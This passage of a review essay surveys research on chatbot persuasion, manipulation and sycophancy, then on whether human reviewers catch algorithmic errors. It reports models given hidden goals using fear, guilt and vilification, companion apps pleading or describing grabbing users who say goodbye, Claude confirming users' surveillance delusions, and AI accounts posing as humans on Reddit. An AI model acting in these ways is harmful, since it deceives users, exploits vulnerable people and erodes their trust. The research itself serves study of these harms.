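Knowing which side the chatbot is on may help more. In a 2026 experiment, *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, ChatGPT tried to move people from common misconceptions about economics to the view most economists hold, and it was less persuasive when people perceived it as politically biased. Most people in the control group did not yet have strong opinions about the politics of chatbots, so the effects may shrink as politicians start to accuse AI companies of bias. Unfortunately,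 the same suspicion would also make people less likely to accept accurate corrections.

### Newer models and campaign adverts

In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) compared chatbots with real campaign adverts and tested models released after the British experiments. They used two American issues, a $15 minimum wage and whether illegal immigrants should qualify for the lower college fees that state residents pay.

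Chen and colleagues ran their first experiment in August 2025 with 12,988 people. On immigration, a campaign video of 30 to 60 seconds raised the share of people who supported the policy by 13.5 percentage points, while chatbots raised it by 20.3 on average. On the minimum wage, chatbots raised opposition by 13.6 points. The researchers estimated the effect of a video at 5.9 points from an earlier study, because a technical fault had left their own video blank. These figures are changes in the share of people who supported or opposed a policy, so they are not comparable with shifts on a 100-point scale. The chatbots also had more time than the videos to make their case, with about 600 words over seven turns. A fairer test of whether AI persuades better than people might use a human canvasser who talks for just as long.

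In the second experiment, run in November 2025 with 6,157 participants, each chatbot argued against what the participant already believed. Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed the most minds, at 18.7 percentage points, followed by GPT-5 at 15.6, Gemini 3 at 14.7 and Grok 4 at 11.8. The order was much the same on both issues, although the margins of error in the pooled results overlap. Companies have since released several stronger models, so this ranking may not apply to current models.

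Chen and colleagues copied the British instruction to use facts and found that it no longer helped overall. It seemed to help Claude and Grok slightly, but it cut GPT-5's effect from 20.4 points to 11.0. They then had a model rate 4,790 conversations for ten persuasion strategies. Conversations with more explicit sources and numbers were hardly more persuasive. Calls to action, such as suggesting that the person sign a petition, had the strongest association with persuasion. Rebutting people and admitting uncertainty or trade-offs were both associated with smaller shifts.

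These are only correlations. A chatbot may suggest a petition because the person has already started to agree, so the suggestion may be a result of persuasion rather than a cause. The ratings also measure something different from Hackenburg and colleagues' count of claims, since a chatbot can make twenty claims without naming a source. Still, the later study casts doubt on whether including as many facts as possible is the best strategy for every model. The more stable finding is that chatbots can change political opinions, using whatever methods a particular model is good at.

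### Hidden goals and manipulative tactics

None of this separates manipulation from honest argument. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to measure them separately in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026). They treated manipulative tactics in the chatbot's replies as a sign of process harm, and changes in people's beliefs and behaviour as a rough stand-in for outcome harm.

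They ran nine experiments with 10,101 people, covering public policy, finance and health in the United Kingdom, the United States and India. The model was Gemini 3 Pro. They assigned each participant to one of three conditions:

- In the explicit condition, the model had a hidden goal and instructions to use manipulative tactics.
- In the non-explicit condition, it had the hidden goal but no instruction to use those tactics, and the researchers told it not to deceive people or invent misinformation.
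- In the control condition, people read a set of cards that also favoured one side.

The health experiments resemble the case of the man and his supplements. Participants who chose sleep as their topic compared two supplements the researchers had invented, one that worked quickly but might leave them groggy and one that was slower and gentler. After talking to the chatbot or reading the cards, they rated the two again and could give up part of their bonus payment for a trial supply. In the finance experiments, participants could stake a bonus on an investment strategy, and in the public policy experiments they could sign a petition or donate. These choices make the study more informative than one that only asks for opinions, because people believed they were spending real money.

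Akbulut and colleagues looked for eight tactics, which they call manipulative cues:

- appeals to guilt
- appeals to fear
- vilifying other groups or people
- making people doubt their surroundings
- making people doubt their own perception
- false promises
- pressure to conform
- false urgency or scarcity

An AI judge, which the researchers had checked against human ratings, searched only the public policy conversations for manipulative cues. It found at least one in 30.3% of replies when the model had instructions to manipulate, and in 8.8% when it had only the hidden goal. The most common cues were appeals to fear, appeals to guilt and vilification. The 8.8% figure matters more for ordinary products, because a company is more likely to tell its chatbot to sell a supplement than to frighten people.

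The extra manipulation often had little measurable effect. In public policy, both versions of the chatbot changed more beliefs than the cards did, with no significant difference between the two versions. In finance, where the chatbot had its largest effects, the explicit instructions increased only the share of people who became more confident in a view they already held. In health, the chatbot with explicit instructions got more people to switch supplements than the cards did, but the version with only a hidden goal was worse than the cards at strengthening existing preferences. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that the model's safeguards on health made it repetitive, and that the cards, which imitated customer reviews, may have been unusually convincing.

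Individual tactics also had mixed results. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change in the chatbot's direction, while vilifying others and making people doubt their surroundings were associated with more. The researchers did not correct for the number of correlations they tested, so some may be due to chance. The results also differed between countries, especially between India and the other two. A company that tests its chatbot only on Americans discussing politics therefore learns little about how it will affect an Indian customer choosing a supplement.

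Because the cards were slanted too, the study shows whether a slanted chatbot persuades people more than slanted reading material does, but not how much worse off people were than they would have been with balanced advice. The success rates also count everyone who changed their mind, including anyone who did so for a good reason.

In a trial reported in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave 233 people hypothetical problems about purchases or emotional conflicts. Each problem had one good option and three harmful ones. Participants rated the options before and after talking to an AI assistant. The comparison assistant tried to help by giving balanced advice. A second assistant had a hidden goal of promoting a harmful option, and a third had the same hidden goal plus a list of psychological tactics.

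In the financial problems, people moved towards a harmful option in 61.4% of cases after talking to the assistant with a hidden goal, 59.6% after talking to the one that also had a list of tactics, and 28.3% after talking to the helpful assistant. (The paper's abstract gives different numbers, including 35.8% for the helpful assistant, but the gap is large either way.) In the emotional problems, the rates were 42.3%, 41.5% and 12.8%. Adding tactics to the hidden goal did not raise the rate in either set of problems.

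Most people who talked to the manipulative assistants still called them helpful. In the financial problems, 13.2% of those whose assistant had only a hidden goal mentioned signs of an ulterior motive, compared with 28.9% of those whose assistant also had manipulative tactics. The sample was small, and nobody lost any money. Obvious pressure may put people on their guard, which would help explain why appeals to fear and guilt did badly in the Google DeepMind study. Both studies suggest that regulators should examine the goal a company gives its chatbot as well as the chatbot's wording.

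### Outside the survey

These effects could be smaller outside an experiment. Nearly all the participants were paid to take part through online platforms, and they had to talk to the chatbot about a subject the researchers had chosen. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that long, fact-filled conversations persuade best but that few people may want them in ordinary life. A bored voter can close the window, and she will also hear from relatives, newspapers and perhaps a rival chatbot.

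Other differences between these experiments and everyday use could make the effects larger. A chat of six or nine minutes cannot show what happens when someone relies on the same chatbot for months and comes to trust it. Akbulut and colleagues did not study companionship or romance, and Sabour and colleagues screened out people whose health might make them vulnerable. Researchers also cannot ethically cause serious harm, so no experiment of this kind can directly show the significant harm needed for the AI Act's ban to apply.

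The researchers gave nearly all of these chatbots a side to argue for. The results therefore show what a chatbot can do for someone who wants to persuade people, but they are little evidence of how often ordinary chatbots push people towards a view when nobody has asked them to.

Researchers from the University of Zurich tried to avoid an artificial setting by not telling anyone about their experiment. From November 2024, they posted more than 1,700 AI-written comments on Change My View, a Reddit forum where people state an opinion and invite others to argue against it. The accounts posed as human. One claimed to be a rape survivor, and another a Black man who opposed the Black Lives Matter movement. For some comments, a model first guessed the recipient's age, gender, ethnicity and politics from their earlier posts.

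According to the team's draft results, the AI comments changed people's minds several times as often as human comments did. The forum's users mark replies that changed their view, so the measure comes from unpaid people who chose to be there. But the researchers did not publish the study, which makes the figure hard to check. Users who thought they were reading a trauma survivor's testimony may also have responded more to the invented experience than to the argument.

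The forum's moderators revealed the experiment in April 2025 and objected that it broke their rule against undisclosed AI comments. Reddit threatened legal action, and the university gave the lead researcher a formal warning. The team replied that the benefits of the research outweighed its risks. The team thus treated users' consent as one consideration among several, while the moderators treated it as a requirement. The team had deceived users to find out how easily AI could influence them. On Kant's view, the moderators have the better case, because users had no more chance to agree to the experiment than a lender has to agree to a false promise of repayment.

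### Whether a flood of facts is manipulation

A chatbot could change someone's mind with 25 claims in nine minutes without using guilt, fear or false urgency. More than a third of those claims could be inaccurate, as they were for GPT-4o. Google DeepMind's judge might find no manipulative cues in the conversation, because its eight cues don't include ordinary factual errors or one-sided selection of facts. Of the four versions of the supplement advice, the judge would clearly flag only the one with the false deadline.

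Whether this chatbot manipulates people depends on the philosophical account. On Sunstein's 2016 definition it does not seem very manipulative, since facts appeal to people's capacity to deliberate more than a touching story does. On Noggle's account it manipulates people if its errors give them false beliefs. The reward model fits Klenk's account of manipulation almost perfectly, because it ranks replies without regard to whether they give the listener good reasons.

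It seems most useful to judge the number of claims separately from their quality. Twenty-five claims in nine minutes is about one every 22 seconds, which is too fast for anyone to check, but persuasion at that rate could still be rational. Readers can reasonably rely on a good textbook that contains more facts than they can check, if its publisher takes care to get them right. Someone who relies in the same way on a chatbot that its developer has optimised only for persuasion is trusting a process that does not reward accuracy.

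Dense factual argument can also lead people towards the truth. In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, 955 people who believed a conspiracy theory or another poorly supported claim talked to a model that used facts to argue against it. They became less confident in the belief, whether they thought they were talking to an AI tool or a human expert. This suggests they responded to the content of the messages rather than simply deferring to a machine.

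The best-known study, from 2024, reported that a chatbot called DebunkBot reduced belief in a conspiracy theory by 20% on average. Retraction Watch, in *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*, reports that the journal issued an expression of concern after the researchers found inconsistencies in their data. The researchers say that a reanalysis supports the original findings. If they are right, honest evidence sometimes persuades people whom many had considered unreachable, so defenders of epistemic paternalism have less need for flattery or scare stories.

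A rule that chatbots must be accurate would therefore address part of the problem, and it might disadvantage honest persuaders very little. But it would allow the one-sided supplement advice, which would pass a fact-check. Rand points out that arguments built entirely on accurate claims can still mislead by what they leave out.

Training an AI to persuade may encourage it to leave out uncertainty and trade-offs. In Chen and colleagues' conversations, people changed their opinions less when the AI admitted them. If this reflects a real effect, a company that trains its chatbot on whichever replies sell the most supplements will gradually train it to stop mentioning that the trials were small.

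## What chatbot logs and product audits show

To learn what chatbots do when no experimenter has told them what to argue for, researchers have to study logs of real conversations or test products as sold. The logs include people in distress, such as a frightened man asking whether his family is spying on him. But logs have no control group, so researchers cannot tell from them what he would have believed if he had never asked.

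### Beliefs, values and actions in real conversations

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. The two lead researchers work at Anthropic. They consider a person disempowered to the extent that their beliefs are false, their value judgments are not really their own, or their actions don't fit their values. A transcript seldom reveals someone's values, so the researchers mostly measured "disempowerment potential", meaning the risk that a conversation could have one of these effects. They distinguished three kinds:

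- **Reality distortion:** the chatbot confirms or supplies false beliefs. In severe cases it confirms a delusion, for example about a government plot.
- **Value judgment distortion:** the user leaves moral judgments to the chatbot, for example by asking it whether an absent partner is a bad person and accepting the verdict.
- **Action distortion:** the user leaves personal decisions to the chatbot, for example by letting it write every message in a romance.

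A small Claude model first removed clearly irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and those in which the user had malicious aims. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated the rest on a four-step scale from none to severe. It also wrote summaries, which the system grouped so that the researchers could describe patterns without reading private chats.

Severe reality distortion potential was the most common of the three severe kinds, occurring in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Each of the other two occurred in more than one conversation in 10,000. The rates varied widely by topic. When moderate cases are included, about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least one kind of potential, compared with less than 1% of those about software development, which made up around 40% of all conversations.

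Claude's more common failing in these conversations was agreeing too readily with what users already suspected. It seldom invented falsehoods. In one group of chats, people who believed they were under surveillance asked whether they were crazy, and Claude affirmed their suspicions with words like "CONFIRMED". Users typically asked for the verdicts and scripts and rarely objected to them. This looks much more like sycophancy than a deliberate attempt to change users' minds.

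Some conversations contained signs of harm. In 0.048% of them, users seemed to have adopted a false belief, and some had ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators because of it. Most still held the belief. In 0.018%, users had acted against their own values, typically by sending a message that Claude had drafted, and several expressed regret, saying things like "it wasn't me". The researchers found no such signs involving value judgments, but they could detect harm only if the user mentioned it in the same conversation.

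### What a rate of 0.076% means

A rate of 0.076% would amount to many conversations on a popular chatbot. Sharma and colleagues imagine a service with 100 million conversations a day:

100,000,000 × 0.00076 = 76,000 conversations a day with severe reality distortion potential

About one Claude conversation in 300 showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable, for instance in an acute crisis. At that rate, the imagined service would have more than 300,000 such conversations a day. The number of people could be lower, because one person in a crisis may start several conversations. A different chatbot with different users could also have a much higher or lower rate than Claude.

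Classifier errors matter more when what is being counted is rare. In the sample, 0.076% is about 1,140 conversations. If the classifier wrongly rated one harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe, it would produce about 750 false alarms, roughly two thirds of that total. In the researchers' checks, more than 95% of the classifier's ratings were within one step of a human's, but that includes cases where the classifier chose "severe" and the human chose "moderate".

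The first screening also missed about a tenth of the conversations that had moderate or severe signs of any kind. The classifier cannot detect what a transcript leaves out. If Claude had given the man a one-sided summary of the supplement trials, that could count as moderate reality distortion, but the classifier might not detect that a trial was missing. Sharma and colleagues warn against treating the rates as precise, and it seems safest to take them as orders of magnitude.

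Outsiders cannot repeat the study because only Anthropic has the conversations. The researchers published their prompts and rating scales, so another company could apply them to its own logs, but the companies that would get the worst results have the least reason to do so. A low rate at Anthropic is not evidence of a low rate elsewhere.

### Why users like these conversations

Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations only for a limited time, so the researchers looked for a trend in more than 500,000 conversations, from late 2024 to late 2025, that users had marked with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The share with moderate or severe potential rose over the period, especially around June 2025, but stayed below 10%.

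The rate rose partly because people talked to Claude more about personal matters, but it also rose within those topics. The rise roughly coincided with the release of two new Claude models, but it was gradual, and the people giving feedback may have changed too. For example, if better models lead to fewer complaints about broken code, personal conversations will make up a larger share of the feedback even if they haven't changed. The data therefore cannot show whether Claude became more harmful.

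Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential of every kind. They did so even when they appeared to have adopted a false belief, presumably because they thought the chatbot had told them the truth. Ratings fell below average when users had acted on what the chatbot said and regretted it.

A company that trained a chatbot on such ratings could end up rewarding the behaviour. Sharma and colleagues tested this with one of Anthropic's preference models, which score possible replies during training. On 360 artificial prompts designed to invite disempowering answers, choosing the replies that the model scored highest did not reduce the share of such answers, or raise it much. The preference model was therefore less of a problem than raw ratings might be.

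### How companion apps answer a goodbye

Researchers can test a product without the company's logs. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025), a Harvard Business School working paper, examined how six popular companion apps respond when a user wants to leave. The users were simulated, although the abstract calls the 1,200 farewells "real". GPT-4o chatted with each app for four exchanges, and the researchers then sent a goodbye from a prepared list. They did this 200 times per app and classified the replies by hand.

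Across five of the apps, 37.4% of replies to users saying goodbye used at least one manipulative tactic. The rates ranged from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz, with Replika at 31%. The sixth app, Flourish, which focuses on well-being, used none in 200 replies.

To test whether the tactics work, De Freitas and colleagues ran a separate randomised experiment with 1,161 American adults. Participants talked to a companion chatbot for 15 minutes and then had to say goodbye. The chatbot replied with an ordinary farewell or one of five tactics from the audit, and participants could then leave or keep chatting for up to ten minutes.

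| Reply to the goodbye | Share of manipulative replies in the audit | Average time people stayed in the experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary farewell | – | 16 seconds |
| Suggesting the user is leaving too soon | 34% | 43 seconds |
| Implying that leaving hurts the chatbot | 21% | 42 seconds |
| Pressing the user to answer a question | 20% | 55 seconds |
| Hinting at something the user will miss | 16% | 98 seconds |
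| Describing physical restraint, such as grabbing an arm | 13% | 63 seconds |
| Ignoring the goodbye | 3% | Not tested |

(The shares add up to more than 100%, presumably because some replies combined tactics.)

All five tactics kept people longer. The paper's reported increase of up to 14 times seems to refer to the number of messages, which rose from an average of 0.23 after an ordinary farewell to 3.60 after a hint that the chatbot had one more thing to say. Time spent in the conversation rose about sixfold. People stayed out of curiosity or wrote back in anger, and the researchers found no sign that enjoyment kept them there. The researchers also read conversations in which people kept writing. In three quarters of these, the person said again that they were leaving, and many people were just being polite to the chatbot.

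The hint kept people chatting longest, yet only about 4% of those who replied to it reacted negatively, compared with a third of those whose chatbot described grabbing them. In a later experiment, manipulative farewells made people more inclined to stop using the app, especially when the language was needy or coercive. Companies therefore have a stronger commercial reason to avoid the crudest tactics than to give up the hint.

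An extra minute is a small harm, and these participants had used the chatbot for only 15 minutes. Someone who has confided in a companion chatbot for months might find it much harder to leave, or have learned to ignore the pleading. The audit cannot show whether a company designed these replies or a model picked them up in training. The researchers talked to randomly chosen popular characters on three of the apps, so some of the arm-grabbing may have been role-play. Whatever the cause, the companies can find these replies as easily as the researchers did. American laws on companion chatbots do not generally forbid them.

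### Siding with the user

General-purpose assistants have a related tendency to tell people that they are in the right. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Science, 2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues measured how often this happens and then tested its effects on people.

The researchers gave 11 models thousands of requests for advice and descriptions of questionable behaviour. These included 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. The researchers chose only posts where the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong, but the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases. Across all the material, the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. The forum's members may be harsher than most people, but the result was similar when the researchers used other people's judgments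 instead.

Three randomised experiments with 2,405 Americans tested how such answers affect people. In the most realistic one, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either endorsed their behaviour or criticised it. On a seven-point scale, those with the sycophantic chatbot rated themselves about one point more in the right and were about half a point less willing to apologise or make amends. The effects were larger in the other two experiments, where participants imagined themselves in a conflict from the forum. Telling them that the answer came from a human or from an AI did not significantly change these effects.

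People also trusted the sycophantic chatbot more, although its agreement with them did not make its advice more reliable. They were more likely to want to use it again, and many called it "objective" or "fair".

The experiments compared an approving chatbot with a critical one, with no neutral chatbot, because people often took neutral answers as approval. Some of the difference may therefore come from the critical chatbot making people doubt themselves. When participants described their own conflicts, nobody heard the other side, so some of those who felt more in the right may have been correct. The evidence that models side with users too often is stronger than the evidence that any particular user was misled.

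### Flattery in spoken conversations

Sycophancy and persuasion do not necessarily go together. In *The AI's Poker Face*, Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026) had 616 people in the United Kingdom either talk aloud with GPT-4o about feminism for up to 12 minutes or, in the control group, record their own views. Without ever telling the chatbot to persuade anyone, they randomly instructed it to maintain that feminism had not gone far enough or that it had gone too far, or gave it no position.

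On an 11-point scale, the first instruction moved opinions almost one point towards the chatbot's position, and the second moved them about 0.4 points. The chatbot without a position also moved people about 0.4 points, towards the view that feminism had not gone far enough. This is some of the more direct evidence that a chatbot can shift opinions when nobody has asked it to. The cause could be a slant in the model or a better supply of arguments on one side. The study covered only one topic and one model, which OpenAI has since retired.

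An AI judge found sycophancy in 87% to 98% of the conversations, depending on the instructions. People in sycophantic conversations felt better, thought the chatbot agreed with them more and found it more persuasive. But sycophancy had no measurable association with how far opinions moved, so people's sense of being persuaded was a poor guide to whether they had changed their minds.

The researchers assigned the chatbot's position at random, but not its sycophancy. Only about one conversation in ten lacked sycophancy, which leaves few for comparison. Frantzi and colleagues also counted a chatbot as sycophantic if it disagreed so gently that the user's view went effectively unchallenged. Their result therefore doesn't contradict the finding by Cheng and colleagues, who tested open approval of what people had done. Such approval might convince people that they don't owe someone an apology,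 even if a chatbot doesn't change their political views.

### Companionship and loneliness

Gallup and the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital surveyed 15,925 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries between May and August 2026. In the median country, 33% had used AI as a companion or friend and 68% had asked it for advice about a worry or decision, according to Pplware's *Amigos reais ou virtuais?*. These figures include anyone who has ever used AI this way, so they don't measure how many young people depend on a chatbot. Gallup used non-random online samples in 14 of the countries, according to Infobae's *Un tercio de los jóvenes de 15 a 22 años usa chatbots* (2026), so the percentages may not hold for all young people there.

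Young people who used AI as a companion had about 70% higher odds of severe loneliness, after the researchers adjusted for other factors. The percentage increase in probability is smaller than the increase in odds. If 25% of other young people were severely lonely, for example, about 36% of companion users would be.

Gallup questioned each person only once, so it cannot tell whether chatbots make people lonely or lonely people turn to chatbots. Something the survey did not measure, such as a recent move to a new town, could also cause both loneliness and chatbot use. A survey that followed the same people over time would help, and an experiment that randomly gave some of them a companion would help more. In the median country, 93% had a close friend they saw in person, so most young people who use companions are probably not replacing all their friends with them.

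### Users who value the help

Among American adults who use the internet, 27% have significant social or emotional interactions with AI, and a third of those consider their chatbot a friend, according to Elon University's *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on ‘The Rise of AI Companions’*. Newsday reports that half of these users say talking to AI makes them feel better when they are stressed or upset.

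Bye and Kuhlmann (2026), in *The Epistemic Politics of AI Anthropomorphism*, argue that regulators, companies and clinicians too often treat people who form relationships with chatbots as deluded. They accept that products which simulate affection for profit can exploit users. But many users know what they are talking to, and if officials treat every defence of the relationship as a further symptom, nothing users say will be believed. When OpenAI retired GPT-4o in 2026, by one estimate 800,000 people lost a chatbot they used, and critics cited their protests as proof of unhealthy dependence. Bye and Kuhlmann think this attitude mainly harms neurodivergent and isolated people, some of whom have to choose between talking to an AI and talking to nobody.

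This is a good objection to counting attachment itself as harm. Sharma and colleagues partly agree, since they don't regard deferring to a chatbot as disempowering in itself, and they allow that the high ratings might reflect a lasting wish to defer. But users are better judges of some things than others. A woman who believes her neighbours are following her is the best judge of whether a conversation comforted her, but she may not be the best judge of whether the belief is true. A thumbs-up she gives minutes after the chatbot agreed with her is no further evidence that it is.

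It would be more useful to ask people weeks later whether they still stand by what they believed or did, as Prunkl's account of authenticity suggests, but logs of single conversations cannot show this. The companion apps' goodbyes don't require such a follow-up, because the users had already said they wanted to leave.

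## Experiments on whether human reviewers catch machine errors

Laws that require a person to check a system's output assume that people can tell when the system is wrong. Reviewers can fail by accepting a wrong output or overriding a right one. Most experiments on reviewers have had discouraging results. But Grimon and Mills (2026), in *Better Together?*, report a large field trial in which social workers made better decisions with a risk score than without it, and probably better ones than the score alone would have produced.

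### The case against reviewers in 2022

Green argued in 2022 that people mostly cannot do the checking that oversight policies assign to them. He thought the evidence counted against policies that restrict solely automated decisions, policies that stress that officials keep their discretion, and policies that demand "meaningful" human involvement.

Part of his evidence concerned automation bias, in which people may fail to act because a system gave no alert, or follow its advice despite contradictory evidence. For example, London police officers who checked matches from a live facial recognition system judged them correct at three times the actual rate. But people also rejected good advice. American judges often overrode algorithmic recommendations to release defendants, and so detained more people than the algorithms recommended. Green found one exception in an evaluation of a child protection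 tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff overrode many of the algorithm's errors.

He also thought the task was unreasonable. Agencies usually adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, and then ask the same staff to judge its predictions, which is harder than making a prediction. He therefore called the protection "a false sense of security". He proposed that agencies show beforehand that their oversight works. Showing this depends on experiments like the ones below.

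### What hundreds of experiments show on average

The largest summary of newer experiments, by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) in *AutoAnalysis*, combined 1,955 results from 420 papers on people working with generative AI. People with AI did 0.53 standard deviations better than people alone. Only 171 of the results included a test of the AI alone, and in those, people with AI did 0.35 standard deviations worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. A 2024 meta-analysis by the same researchers, mostly of older kinds of AI, found a similar pattern.

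For a bank deciding whether to add a reviewer to software it already uses, the comparison with the AI alone matters more. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) divides the 2024 results by whether people or the AI performed better at the task. Where people were better, the two together outperformed either alone by 0.46 standard deviations. Where the AI was better, adding a person made the result 0.54 standard deviations worse than using the AI alone.

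The bank can't use these averages to predict how many mistakes its own reviewer will catch. Results varied greatly between experiments, and the tasks included creative work as well as decisions. AI agents also did nearly all the searching and data extraction for the 2026 analysis, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage.

The averages also measure reviewers against a high standard. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three things that effective oversight might mean: a person taking over when a system fails, a person detecting its errors, and the two doing better together than either would alone. A reviewer who does not meet the third standard could still be useful in an emergency.

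In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tested something closer to ordinary checking. They told participants that a version of GPT-4 was right most of the time but not always. In one of two experiments, participants read the model's long answers and could look things up online. Afterwards they were more confident in the answers, including the wrong ones. People who search the web for support for an answer can usually find some, so more time and internet access may not be enough for a reviewer to catch errors.

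Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed an earlier experiment in which people working with a model had done better than either alone. They found that these people probably succeeded partly because they had knowledge the model lacked. On questions of general knowledge, this advantage shrinks as models improve. But a loan officer can keep it by phoning an applicant and learning, for example, that she was in hospital. Even a much better model would not have that information unless somebody supplied it.

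### Judges who override risk scores

Researchers have often studied American bail judges because many of them see a risk score and are free to ignore it. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023), Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied judges in a large mid-Atlantic city. By law, the judges could consider only the risk that a defendant would fail to appear in court or commit a new crime before trial.

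Nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done if released. But the court assigned cases to judges roughly at random, and some judges released many more people than others. The researchers could therefore estimate how many defendants would have misbehaved if each judge had released the same share of people but followed the algorithm in choosing them.

In the study, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. The overrides of nearly 70% were no better than random. On average, overriding raised the misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points, an increase of 15%.

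The other 10% of judges did better than the algorithm. They had about as much experience as their colleagues and used the recorded facts similarly, but they made better use of information the algorithm did not have. In a survey, they gave more weight to defendants' mental health, drug problems and finances, while the less successful judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The less successful judges also detained more low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for serious violence while on release. The study included 62 judges, according to the review *Man and Machine* by Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), so the successful group was only about six people.

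A randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, had a different result. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports interim data on 1,891 cases in which a judge either saw or did not see an algorithm's recommendation about cash bail. The judge's decisions matched the recommendation in 70% of cases when the judge had not seen it and 76% when the judge had. Seeing it did not measurably improve the judge's accuracy. The algorithm alone would have done worse than the judge at predicting missed court dates and new violent crime, because it tended to recommend cash bail for people who would have behaved well without it.

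The two studies are compatible, since they concern different tools and different judges, and the Wisconsin trial covered only one judge. Together they suggest that a court has to measure how well both its judges and its software perform, rather than assume that either will be better.

Reviewing the wider research, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi find that risk scores have had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing. Judges often override the scores and show little sign of relying on them too much. In Virginia, the influence of the recommendations declined over time. Automation bias is therefore probably not the main problem in American courts. It could still be a serious problem in a bank where an employee has four minutes per file and much less authority than a judge.

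Judges may also follow a recommendation even when it gives them no new information about the defendant. Albright studied bail judges who received recommendations in some cases but not others. In marginal cases, a lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30–40%. One explanation is that judges expect less blame for releasing someone if the algorithm recommended leniency.

### Whether reviewers stop discrimination

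Lawmakers also expect reviewers to stop discriminatory outputs, but reviewers sometimes add discrimination. *Ghosting the Machine* (2023) describes a Kentucky tool meant to help reform bail. Judges ignored its lenient recommendations more often for Black defendants than for similar white defendants, so racial disparities in release grew. In Virginia, judges sentenced Black defendants more harshly than others with the same risk score.

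There is less evidence on whether people resist a biased machine. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026), a study of gender bias in recruiting, cites an experiment called *No Thoughts Just AI*. According to its subtitle, the main result is that biased hiring recommendations from language models alter human decisions.

*Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) tested a possible remedy by having participants make parole decisions without help, with an AI's recommendation, and with a recommendation plus an explanation of the AI's fairness. The explanations made decisions fairer, but someone has to measure the AI's bias before anyone can explain it. The experiment is therefore better evidence that people can act on a warning about bias than that they would notice it unaided.

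It would be surprising if human reviewers often caught bias in a machine's decisions. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) points out that a person can't identify a decision as biased without knowing what the unbiased decision would have been. A loan officer can check the records and find that a debt in a woman's file belongs to someone else, but the records won't show that a man with the same history would have scored four points higher. The officer would also have to apply EU discrimination law, which depends heavily on context, and could not simply rely on the developer's statistical measure of fairness.

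Gaube and colleagues give group fairness as an example of what overseers can monitor over days or weeks instead of file by file. This seems right, since discrimination is mainly visible across many decisions.

### A trial in child protection

Grimon and Mills carried out their trial in a Colorado county where teams of about five social workers meet to decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. The teams investigate about 30% of reports. For 17 months from November 2020, the researchers randomly chose whether the teams saw each household's risk score. The trial covered 4,681 children named in 2,832 reports.

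The score ran from 1 to 20 and reflected how likely a child was to be placed in foster care within two years. It was based mostly on records of the family's past contact with child protection, nearly all of which workers could already look up, and did not factor in the new allegation. Workers didn't have to consult the score, but they did in at least 73% of decisions. They could still decide whether to investigate.

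Children whose teams could see the score had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries afterward, or about 13 per 100 children instead of 17. The *p*-value was 0.068, just above the usual threshold of 0.05, so this result alone is only suggestive. An index of six kinds of hospital visit associated with maltreatment fell by 0.05 standard deviations (*p* = 0.046). The researchers had chosen the six kinds in advance, but not the way they combined them.

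All six kinds of visit became less common, and the share of children with extremely high levels of harm fell by 60%, though the researchers had not planned that last analysis. They found no clear change in repeat reports or foster care placements, and the trial was too small to detect even fairly large changes in placements. The evidence that the score reduced harm is good but not conclusive.

With the score, the teams did not investigate more families or more children with high scores. They seem to have chosen better among all the reports. Children they decided not to investigate later came to less harm than uninvestigated children in the control group. When investigators visited, they found injuries on about 11% of children, compared with 6% without the score.

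The teams' notes suggest how this happened. When the score was available, the notes more often mentioned siblings, custody and changes in a family's circumstances. Grimon and Mills think the score saved workers some of the effort of piecing together a family's history, so they could concentrate on what the new allegation meant given that history. Almost all the benefits were in complicated cases, such as those with uncertainty in the notes.

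The law did not permit a third group in which the algorithm decided alone, so the researchers estimated what it would have done. They assumed that it would investigate the 30% of children with the highest scores, and that children investigated by the workers but not by the algorithm would have been no worse off without a visit. Although the second assumption favored the algorithm, the teams using the score still appeared to do better than it under realistic estimates of how much an investigation helps, but the difference was not statistically significant.

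The algorithm alone would also have investigated more Hispanic and low-income families than the workers did. In the control group, workers investigated low-scoring Black children far more often than other low-scoring children. This gap largely disappeared when workers could see the score, but only about 170 Black children took part, so that finding is tentative.

### Why the social workers did better than most judges

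The teams made the decision themselves, with the score as one more piece of information, rather than checking a decision that a machine had already made. The trial is therefore much stronger evidence for giving skilled workers a score than for asking an employee to approve a system's refusals.

They also had private information that the algorithm did not have, most importantly the allegation itself. Private information helps only if it is relevant and the person knows how much weight to give it. A new report that someone has hit a child bears directly on whether to investigate. The bail judges had private information too, but most of them used it badly. Many gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, which does little to predict misconduct.

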